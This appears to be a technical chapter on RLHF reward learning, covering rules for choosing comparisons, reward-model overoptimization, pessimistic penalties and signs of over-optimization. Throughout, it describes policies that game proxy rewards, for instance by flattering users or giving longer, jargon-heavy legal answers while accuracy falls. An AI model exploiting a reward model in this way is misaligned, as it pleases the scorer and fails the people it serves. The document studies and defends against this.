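*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule for choosing comparisons when the reward is linear. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights that predicted the opposite answer, and the rule picks the comparison with the largest total reduction under whichever answer reduces it less. If raters never err, a good comparison rules out half of the remaining weights. With noisy raters, the rule can select worthless comparisons, such as one between two identical behaviors. Every set of weights then gives each answer a 50% probability, so either answer halves the probability of all weights. The rule counts this as the largest possible reduction, even though it doesn't help identify the right weights.

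**Information gain** avoids this mistake by subtracting the rater's noise. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proposed it for reward learning in *Asking Easy Questions*. With h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the score is

h(p̄) − (average of h(p) over the plausible models).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the developer knew the true reward. For identical behaviors both terms are 1 bit, so the score is 0. When the disagreement is small, the score is roughly proportional to the variance of p divided by p̄(1 − p̄). The same variance therefore counts 2.4 times as much at an average prediction of 88% as at 50%, because the rater's answer is less noisy at 88%. This adjustment depends on the noise model, so if raters sometimes answer at random and the developer assumes pure Bradley–Terry noise, the rule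 overrates pairs with large reward gaps.

**D-optimal design** shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights of a linear reward. It selects the feature difference z that raises log det H the most, where H is the matrix from the previous section. The increase is

log(1 + zᵀ H⁻¹ z) = log(1 + u(z)²).

In this form, the rule assumes that every answer is equally noisy. It also treats every direction as equally important, so it will use labels on a feature that no rater cares about and no policy will ever change, such as the wind patterns in Soares's example.

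**Near-tie selection** picks the pair with the smallest predicted reward gap, |r(y) − r(y′)|. This makes sense if the rater never errs, because close comparisons are the hardest to predict. But a Bradley–Terry rater answers them almost at random. If the true gap is 0.1, it takes about 1,600 labels for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero, and a policy that chooses the worse response loses only 0.1 in reward.

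**Large-gap selection** instead picks pairs for which the model predicts a large reward gap. The labels are rarely wrong, which helps if labels on close pairs are mostly noise. But if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a pair with a gap of 4 gives only a fourteenth as much information about the size of the gap as a label on a tied pair. The rule can therefore use the whole budget confirming what the model already predicts. Melikidze and colleagues' variant, DeltaUCB, reduces this risk by adding the uncertainty to the predicted gap, so it also selects pairs whose gap might be large.

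### The rules on the flattery example

The table lists scores for five candidate pairs, calculated from the fitted weights (2, 1, 0) and the uncertainties of 0.14, 0.20 and 1.00 from the previous section. The last pair consists of two identical answers.

| New pair differs in | Predicted gap | Variance of p | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Rise in log det H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
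| Correctness | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Length | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Correctness, with flattery on the other side | 2 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement and information gain both select the flattery pair. Volume removal and near-tie selection give it the same score as the pair of identical answers. Near-tie selection can choose the flattery pair only because the flattery weight happens to start at a value that makes the predicted gap 0. If the weight started at 3, the rule would not select the pair, even though no rater has judged flattery.

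D-optimal design ranks the mixed pair slightly higher because the simple formula doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. If the developer weights every comparison by p(1 − p), as the Bradley–Terry model implies, the flattery pair scores 0.22 and the mixed pair 0.11.

Ten flattery comparisons lower the uncertainty about flattery from 1.0 to 0.30. Ten more correctness comparisons would lower the uncertainty about correctness only from 0.14 to 0.13 and leave flattery at 1.0. But the benefit of repetition declines quickly. The first flattery comparison raises log det H by 0.69, the second by 0.41 and the third by 0.29, and after 26 flattery comparisons, a length comparison raises it more. Without the factor p(1 − p), H doesn't depend on the answers, so a developer can update it after each pick and plan a varied batch before collecting any answers.

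### What the experiments found

Selection helped more in some recent experiments than in others. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested selection on control tasks, and the other three studies in the table tested it on language models.

| Study | Candidates | Rule | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | Large gaps, allowing for uncertainty | Random pairs from the same pool | 5,000–10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones for training a policy |
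| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses from the current policy | Disagreement among 100 networks | Training on data collected in advance | Fewer than 20,000 labels match 200,000 |
| Zhou and Biyik | Pairs of short clips | Information gain | Random pairs of clips | As good as random or better for all five uncertainty methods |
| Oh and colleagues | Responses from the current policy | Unpredictable prompts, then large gaps | Random pairs | No consistent gain, at 20 times the computing time |

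Melikidze and colleagues test the most rules for choosing comparisons. They took their prompts from UltraFeedback and used a language model judge to label the comparisons. They used each dataset to train both a DPO policy and a separate reward model. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the scores below are gains over it in points out of 100. The policy score averages four benchmarks, and the reward model score comes from RewardBench 2.

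| Rule | Selected pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible preference probabilities | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap that the uncertainty allows | +12.0 | +33.9 |
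| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small Qwen model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward function at random and treats it as true. Double Thompson sampling makes two draws and compares the top response under each. It is good at finding strong responses, but it pairs them with each other, and the resulting reward model is worse than one trained on random pairs.

The main claim, of matching other datasets with a sixth of the labels, applies to policies. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original dataset of roughly 60,000. Random selection was also a much stronger baseline for reward models than for policies. InfoMax beat it by 1.9 points, just below the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant, while DeltaUCB beat it by 6.1.

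DeltaQwen shows that data can be good for a policy and bad for a reward model. It needs no judge, because it labels the 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. The policy trained on these pairs improved more than under any other rule, but the reward model trained on them was far worse than one trained on random pairs. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity. In terms of the flattery example, the two models' responses probably differ in many features at once, so the comparisons can't show which of those features make a response better.

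InfoMax computes the range for a pair from the two responses' separate intervals. Like the confidence rule in *RewardUQ*, it therefore includes uncertainty that cancels when the responses are compared. For a correct and a wrong answer that are equally flattering, it gives a preference range of 50% to 98%, although the actual range is 87% to 89%. As a result, it can request labels for comparisons whose outcome is already clear.

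Asghari and colleagues report the largest savings in labels. They simulated raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, drawing noisy answers from the Bradley–Terry formula. Their examples show why choosing pairs by disagreement is sensible. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a comment, disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." The often-quoted thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation from curves that end at 200,000.

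The negative result comes from Oh and colleagues, who trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, random selection gave a higher win rate against the starting policy in all three models they tried:

| Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
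| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability, but not reliably. When a weak reward model scored harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points of benchmark accuracy under random selection and only 0.4 under active selection. But when the same reward model scored instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points under active selection and gained 1 under random selection.

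### Why the results conflict

The rules of Oh and colleagues and of Melikidze and colleagues both favor large gaps, yet one did worse than random selection and the other did clearly better. One obvious difference is the candidate pool. With 30 models of very different sizes, a large gap usually means a strong response against a weak one. Sixteen or so responses from one policy are much more alike, so choosing among them helps less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also used only the current policy's responses.

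The source of the predicted gap may matter more. Oh and colleagues computed the gap from the policy's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. Training starts from the reference policy, so at first every response has an implicit reward of 0 and the rule cannot rank candidates. Later, this reward depends heavily on wording, as Razin and colleagues showed. The other studies scored candidates with networks trained on the labels to predict preferences. No experiment has changed only the source of the gap, so this explanation remains a conjecture, but it fits all three language model results.

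Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that any reasonable sample of comparisons is enough to steer them, though they acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. The other results are evidence against this as a general explanation, since selection helped larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

The choice of baseline explains part of the conflict. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving for their full method over training on responses that the original policy generated in advance. Besides selecting pairs actively, their method updates the policy continually and adds a small constant to the training signal, which prevents late collapses. A version with both features but random pairs also did much better than the baseline, so the tenfold figure overstates what selection contributes. Active selection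 improved on that version, but the paper shows the difference only as a gap between two curves.

Oh and colleagues saw no consistent benefit with any judge they tried, from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, so the quality of the labels doesn't explain the negative result. A judge's biases can still determine which rule works. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, using 17 language model judges on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge, and measured the regret of the resulting policy against a reward fitted to separate human data.

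| Selection rule | Regret (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 |
| Highest entropy (near ties) | 13.42 |
| Random | 4.88 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 |

Near-tie selection left the policy worse than it was before any new labels. A small bias can decide a close comparison, so a rule that seeks out close comparisons may collect the judge's biases instead of people's preferences. The best rule in the table gives the judge's bias its own weights and estimates them together with the reward. If a judge may be biased toward length, its labels on length determine only the sum of the human weight and the bias. The rule therefore discounts those labels and favors comparisons that still provide information about human preferences. The rules differed much less in accuracy than in regret, and all of them scored between 57.1% and 58.3% on held-out human choices.

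Zhou and Biyik isolated the effect of the selection rule by giving five uncertainty methods the same clips, simulated raters and budget of 60 comparisons on each of 12 control tasks. Active selection matched or beat random selection for all five methods only when it used information gain. When it used disagreement or entropy, it did worse than random selection for at least one method. Gleave and Irving had likewise found that choosing summaries to label by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. But better reward models did not lead to clearly better behavior in the control tasks, where policies trained on the rewards from all the active methods performed about equally well.

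Developers can test whether a selection rule works better than random sampling in their own setup by using part of the labeling budget on random pairs from the same candidate pool, then comparing reward models trained on equal numbers of selected and random pairs. Some of the random pairs should be held out as the test set, because accuracy on pairs that a rule picked for being difficult or lopsided is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary pairs.

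### Which errors the labels should prevent

Several of these rules try to learn everything about the reward, although a policy depends on only some of it. Han and colleagues derive a rule from the regret of the final policy, with the KL penalty included. For DPO with n comparisons, they prove upper and lower bounds on this regret that are both proportional to

(1/n) · trace(I · Σ⁻¹).

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the compared feature differences, as in the coverage measure of Zhu and colleagues. The matrix I measures how strongly the policy's behavior responds to each weight. The product is large if the policy is sensitive to a weight that the comparisons hardly cover, so the best set of pairs minimizes the trace.

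Suppose each available pair differs in only one feature, and the policy is four times as sensitive to the correctness weight as to the flattery weight. The trace is smallest when correctness gets twice as many comparisons as flattery, because each feature's ideal share is proportional to the square root of its sensitivity. D-optimal design would divide the comparisons equally. If the policy can't change how much it flatters, the trace rule assigns no comparisons to flattery.

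The ideal comparisons to collect depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy and prove that this works nearly as well if the two policies are close. In simulations with 16 candidate responses per prompt, their selection rule reduced regret by 4–44% relative to an existing method based on optimal design. Comparing the responses that the reference policy was most likely to give worked poorly. On real preference data, they selected 80,400 of 160,800 pairs and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model won more often than one trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

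Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead aim to get the order of every pair right with as few labels as possible. They point out that a wide confidence interval is harmless if it lies entirely on one side of zero. A gap known to be between 1 and 5 needs no more labels, but one between −0.2 and 0.4 does. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest value of

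(half-width of the confidence interval) − |predicted gap|,

which is positive only if the interval contains zero. This combines the concern with uncertainty in D-optimal design with the concern for close calls in near-tie selection.

The saving can be large. Suppose d unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1, except for one with a small gap ε. A rule that only reduces the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps collecting labels for pairs that are already settled. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, before constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm, and prove that the main term in its label count is close to the lower bound for any method when the true gaps are moderate. The guarantee weakens from a factor of at most 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2 to a factor of 7 if gaps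 reach 4.

One test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a linear reward head on frozen features and 50 new labels per round. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while near-tie selection started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule outperformed both. The reward model trained on its comparisons also chose better responses in best-of-8 sampling, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

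In the numerical example, however, the greedy rule uses half its 200 labels on the one pair where a mistake loses only 0.1 points. That is worthwhile if the reward model has to rank every pair correctly. If the goal is to train a policy, Han and colleagues' criterion is a closer match, as long as the policy stays near the reference policy used to compute the criterion.

### Features that no rule can ask about

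An acquisition function can only choose among the candidates it receives. If no candidate response flatters the user, every feature difference has a 0 in the third position, and the uncertainty about flattery stays at 1.00 no matter how many labels the developer collects. Han and colleagues need an explicit assumption to exclude this case. They note that if the responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions can't be learned from any number of comparisons. The loops described above also pair only responses to the same prompt, so they can't determine the offset between poems and code.

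A feature missing from the model's representation is harder to notice. Without a flattery feature, H has only two rows, the reported uncertainties are 0.14 and 0.20, and by every rule, little remains to be learned. If raters respond to flattery, their choices look like noise, or the model attributes them to whichever feature tends to accompany flattery.

Sampling more responses from the same policy may not help, since a policy that flatters once in a million responses will rarely supply an example. The developer can instead construct the missing pairs, for instance by editing a response so that only the flattery changes. In an ablation of *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, training on constructed pairs improved rewards on unfamiliar tasks, which is some evidence for this approach. The developer still has to know which features to vary. The tests on unjudged behavior can suggest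 some, as can the high-scoring responses that appear once a policy starts optimizing the reward.

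## Decide how hard to optimize against the reward model

After fitting a reward model, a developer has to decide how far the policy may move to raise its score. Stopping too early gives up improvements that the comparisons could have supported, while going too far raises the score but makes the behavior worse. The developer sets this limit with a KL penalty, a number of samples for best-of-N, or a point at which training stops.

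### How the gold reward rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off in the experiments described in the first section, where a large gold reward model replaces the human raters. They optimized policies against proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the change in gold reward:

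best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a measures how much optimization helps at first, and b measures how quickly the harm from it grows. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (about best-of-1,400), and the gain falls to zero by 25 nats. Halving b doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

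The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no clean formula for that effect.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extrapolation, because random error in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so more optimization never lowers the expected gold reward.

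The KL divergence at the peak for one optimization method doesn't apply to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. At equal proxy reward, the two methods had much more similar gold rewards. A KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

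### How much gain the comparisons can support

The missing formula for data came in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that a policy can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K nats. Their model has a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how much the responses to different prompts overlap. The limit is

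gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain therefore grows roughly like √min(log M, K), and the smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling.

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Let P be the optimized policy, Q the reference policy, and f equal to t times the reward's distance above average. Q chooses without information about the rewards, so the last term is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

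The bound for the data depends on what the comparisons leave out. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. A policy can beat the average only by choosing a compared response that suits the prompt, and there are about 2pM of those. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log m) on average, which leads to the second bound. (The 1 in the formula covers the option of settling for an average response.)

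With 1,000 comparisons and an overlap of p = 0.01, about 20 of the 2,000 compared responses suit the prompt. The upper bound therefore stops rising at log(1 + 20) ≈ 3.04 nats, which is the divergence of best-of-56. The table shows how this changes with more data.

| Comparisons | KL divergence where the bound stops rising | Equivalent best-of-N | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 nats | 56 | 2.5 s |
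| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 545 | 3.3 s |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 5,400 | 3.9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 54,000 | 4.5 s |

Ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples, but a thousand times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain by only 80%.

The ceiling applies to every way of using the comparisons, including the cautious methods below, and it can be well above what a policy achieves. In the first row, even someone who knew the exact rewards of the 20 suitable responses would gain only about 1.9 s. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.01, that requires at least 80,000 comparisons, so the first two rows have only the upper bound. The formula gives the point where further optimization can no longer help, but it doesn't predict when the gold reward will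 start to fall.

### Test the comparison budget

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues labeled pairs of responses with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. They also reweighted the samples as an ideal KL-penalized policy would.

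For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the formula a + b√(log M) fit the peak reward with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a straight line in √M and 0.571 for one in M. Across all proxy sizes and both optimization methods, R² for the √(log M) formula ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 and was lowest when about a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking.

The data therefore clearly show diminishing returns, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M reached an R² of 0.990, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy's labels were noisy. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of data because log M only doubles. The square root fit better for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

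The experiment supports the formula better than the explanation behind it. The researchers used each response in only one pair. In their theoretical model, the only information about a response is then whether it won or lost once. Winners average 0.56 s above the mean, so the gain could not exceed 0.56 s however many pairs the raters judged. The real proxies kept improving, including on prompts not used in training, because a neural network applies what it learns from one response to others. The theoretical model excludes this generalization by assuming that rewards are independent. The number of training prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

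The theory also requires that the developer choose the pairs without knowing their rewards, so it does not cover the active selection described in the previous section. The gold rewards in the experiment were not normally distributed, and the researchers did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. Nobody can measure p for a real dataset. A developer can use the formula to judge how much further a larger dataset lets the policy go, but needs new judgments of the policy's responses to find the actual limit.

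### Optimize a lower estimate

Pessimism replaces the reward model's best guess with a lower estimate where the data are thin. Zhu and colleagues propose a version for linear rewards that scores each policy by

(estimated lead over a baseline) − (error multiplier) · (coverage of that lead).

The coverage measure is √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) from the third section, with a small regularization term added to Σ.

This estimate comes from solving the third section's example with four actions, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. One feature separates the first action from the second and also the fourth from the third, and raters have tested it in n − 1 comparisons. Another feature separates the first two actions from the last two, and raters have tested it in only one comparison.

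Suppose n is 1,001 and one comparison comes out wrong, so the fitted model puts the first action 1.1 points above the third and the fourth action 0.1 points above the third. The plain estimate selects the first action and loses a full point. The simple formula from the section on uncertainty gives an error of about 1.0 for the first action's lead and 0.03 for the fourth's. Subtracting twice the error leaves −0.9 for the first action and 0.04 for the fourth, so the pessimistic estimate selects the fourth action, which is the best.

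The pessimistic policy's regret shrinks like 1/√n with high probability, while the plain estimate's expected regret never falls below 0.1. Because the penalty applies to the difference from a baseline, the method will penalize good actions too if the baseline is poorly covered.

For neural networks, an ensemble can supply the lower estimate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared two rules:

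minimum: the lowest score from any member

variance penalty: (mean score) − λ · (variance of the scores).

They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. They saw no overoptimization with either rule in best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats). Averaging the five scores did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one member's inflated score can still raise the average.

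Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Coste and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, both ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the final gold reward considerably. But neither rule can detect errors that all members of the ensemble share.

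### How much to subtract for uncertainty

The size of the variance penalty is usually a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by treating the reward of each response as a probability distribution. They imagine an adversary who can shift this distribution toward low rewards, but who pays a KL cost with the same coefficient β as the policy's own penalty. The reward that remains is

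effective reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)).

With a large β, shifting the distribution is expensive and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches 0, it approaches the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, it is exactly

mean − variance/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

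| β | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below the ensemble's lowest score. Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the distribution's shape. A variance estimate from five members also has a typical error of about 71%. With the small β common for language models, a developer would do well to check that the result does not fall below the ensemble's minimum. In best-of-N, Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1.

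In the flattery example, the uncertainty was 1.00 for flattery and 0.14 for correctness. With β = 0.1, the penalty relative to a plain wrong answer is 5 points for a flattering answer and 0.1 for a correct one, so the policy will flatter only if the reward model assigns flattery more than 5 points.

The derivation is purely theoretical and depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Hahami and colleagues also derive a second formula, from a Bayesian argument without an adversary, in which the variance term has a plus sign, so uncertainty does not have to lower the reward. A developer who subtracts the variance is choosing to guard against the worst case.

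Another option is to let the policy move less where the reward is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, weight the limit on the policy's change by the variance of each response's score. In a simulation with three possible responses, the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy fell from 39% to 0.15%. They also prove that this chance is never higher than with an unweighted limit. But the weighted limit in the theorem lies entirely inside the unweighted one, so part of the added safety may come from moving less overall.

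Some training algorithms make uncertain scores more influential. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 points and a long, repetitive one 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. After standardization, the repetitive answer gets +1.66 and the good answer −0.15, so training discourages the good answer. Pan and colleagues give less weight to responses whose rewards have wide prediction intervals. They calibrate these intervals on held-out data, and the intervals' statistical guarantee requires new responses to resemble that data, which becomes less true as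 the policy changes.

### Penalize rare responses more strongly

A developer can also get a form of pessimism without estimating uncertainty for each response, by changing how the penalty measures distance from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² divergence = ½ · average under π_ref of (π/π_ref − 1)².

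The χ² divergence is closely related to coverage. If C is the average of π/π_ref over the optimized policy's own responses, then C = 1 + 2 · (χ² divergence). A small χ² divergence therefore means that the reference policy's responses cover the optimized policy well, which a small KL divergence does not guarantee. For example, the policy in the third section gave one response 1% of the time, although the reference policy gave it with probability 10⁻⁴⁶. The KL divergence was only about 1 nat, but the χ² divergence is about 5 × 10⁴¹.

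Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. If rewards range from 0 to R, optimizing with a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). With the combined penalty, the factor is at most on the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

This difference would prevent the failure from the third section, in which a policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 gave a terrible one-in-a-billion response 57% of the time. Under the combined penalty with the same β, that response becomes only about 19 times as likely as before, or roughly 2 in 100 million. The combined penalty would hold back an equally rare excellent response just as much, so the method is poorly suited to tasks where the policy has to discover something new.

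The χPO algorithm is a small change to DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). If the model can represent the right policy, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and its regret shrinks like 1/√n. In one constructed example, DPO's regret shrinks only like 1/log n, even with the best choice of β.

They tested both methods on the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues. The table shows how often the trained policies' summaries won.

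| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With well-chosen settings, the two are about equally good, but a weak penalty or long training does much less damage with χPO. Neither penalty accounts for which responses the raters compared with each other, and the density ratio doesn't either.

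### When a conservative start backfires

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that a policy exploits the reward model more if its earlier training kept it closer to the reference policy. The researchers trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO, using penalties β of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38 for moving away from the reference. They then trained each copy further against a proxy reward, the average score of three reward models, while tracking its accuracy on grade-school math as the true reward. They measured reward hacking by adding up the gap between the two rewards whenever the proxy was higher. This total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

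The evidence is weak. Three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The measure scales each reward by its starting value, which makes the gap unstable. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million, and negative values don't count toward the measure. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the copies differed in more than their earlier training.

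The proposed explanation has problems too. The paper argues that a high β makes the policy's output less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But entropy, a measure of variety, was nearly the same in all three copies, at about 0.81 to 0.82. The main text's claim that entropy falls as β rises also contradicts the appendix, which proves that entropy rises with β.

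Even if the result holds up, it does not count against the pessimistic estimates described above, because the second stage maximized the ensemble's average score without subtracting anything for disagreement. The paper tests whether a conservative starting point protects a policy that is later optimized without such a penalty, and its results give no reason to rely on that protection.

### What a KL limit protects against

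A KL limit restricts how much damage optimization can do when very bad responses are rare. If true rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, the inequality in the proof above implies that a policy within K nats of it can be at most s√(2K) worse. At 3 nats, that is about 2.4 standard deviations.

The limit protects much less against rare disasters. A policy within 3 nats of the reference policy can give a response about one time in six even if the reference policy gives it only one time in a billion. If that response is harmful enough, the average loss has no useful bound.

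Optimization needs even less KL divergence to exploit errors on common responses. If 30% of the reference policy's responses already share a flaw that the reward model overrates, optimization can raise that share to 100% with a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy example in which the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common. The starting policy had a true reward of 0.31. With tightly limited selection, the true reward fell to 0.04 while the proxy reward reached 0.87.

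A KL limit also measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward model is most reliable near its own training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) classed a policy's response as unsupported if it contained any token that the reward model's training data did not support in that position. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during the policy's training.

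Dai and colleagues therefore assign the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leave the others unchanged. The policy can then move far from where it started, as long as it stays within the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. As with Yu and colleagues' method, though, such text can still have features, such as flattery, whose reward the comparisons don't determine.

### Signs that the limit has been passed

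The clearest sign of over-optimization is that independent judges stop preferring the newer policy while its learned reward keeps rising. A developer can save the policy at regular intervals and have people compare responses from the latest version with those from an earlier one. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 45% for the newer version is good evidence of decline. On tasks with verifiable answers, the developer can measure accuracy instead.

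*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model that GRPO trained on legal questions. The decline began early in a run of 476 steps:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With only 84 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, but a test with 320 questions confirmed the decline. The fully trained model missed 141 questions that it had answered correctly before training, and correctly answered only 4 that it had missed before.

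Developers should check the units of the KL values, because GRPO software often logs the average divergence per token. If these are per-token averages, a value that looks negligible, such as 0.0073, amounts to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer.

The same run showed two other signs of overoptimization. The correlation between the proxy reward and correctness stayed near zero, so a higher score was no longer evidence of a better answer. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. This change in style does not prove overoptimization, since longer answers can be better, but the developer can use it to choose which responses to have people compare first. If the longer answers lose, an earlier version of the policy is the better one to keep.

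## Collect new comparisons as the policy changes

Going back to an earlier version of the policy undoes the damage but leaves the reward model unchanged. To optimize further, a developer needs comparisons of the policy's new behavior, because the original comparisons cover less and less of what the policy does.

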